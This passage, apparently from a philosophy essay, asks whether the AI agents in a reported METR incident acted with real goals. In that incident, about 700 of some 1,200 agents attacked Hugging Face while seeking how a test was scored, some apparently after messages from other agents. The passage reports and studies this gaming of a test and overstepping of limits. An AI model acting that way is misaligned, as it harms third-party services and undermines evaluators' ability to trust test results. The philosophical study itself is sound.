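The explanation implies that most of the agents would have had little reason to attack if they had already known how the scoring worked, even without the answers. It also implies that the agents would have kept looking for the scoring method if they had been given the answers but not the method, and that they would have looked elsewhere if they had learned that Hugging Face held nothing about the scoring.

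Such conditionals can mislead, as they did about the man who turned up his radio, because an agent might have had a backup motive. So the agents should also have had a state that was directed at understanding the scoring and that actually produced the attack. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, include a similar requirement in their definition of agency, that an observer must be able to trace an action causally to the system's internal states. In the systems they describe, beliefs and preferences are separate quantities that anyone can inspect, but the preferences of large language models aren't labelled in this way.

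What an agent writes while it works is useful evidence of why it acts, but the reason it writes down may not be the one that produced its actions. Researchers could test this by changing the written reason in a copy of the agent and seeing whether its actions change to match. The reason may also differ between agents. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and some may have joined only because of messages from others. METR's use of the word "primarily" is consistent with such differences.

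The agents may have wanted to understand the scoring only as a means to a high score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its behaviour will look at least as strongly directed at the nearer outcome as at the distant one. Watching the agents might therefore not reveal whether understanding the scoring was their final goal. But METR's explanation could be true either way, just as a woman can go to a shop to buy shoes even if she wants them only for her evening walks.

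The agents can meet these conditions without being persons, that is, without being able to ask whether understanding the scoring was worth an attack or to answer to Hugging Face for it. The explanation probably requires them to represent the result they were after, so it is not a counterexample to premise 2 of the argument for an agent. It is more of a challenge to premise 3, which says that only an agent with a mind represents results as ends. Without the people who wrote the test, there would have been no scoring to understand. Their work is therefore part of what the agents' goal was about, but the agents could have that goal without anyone wanting them to.
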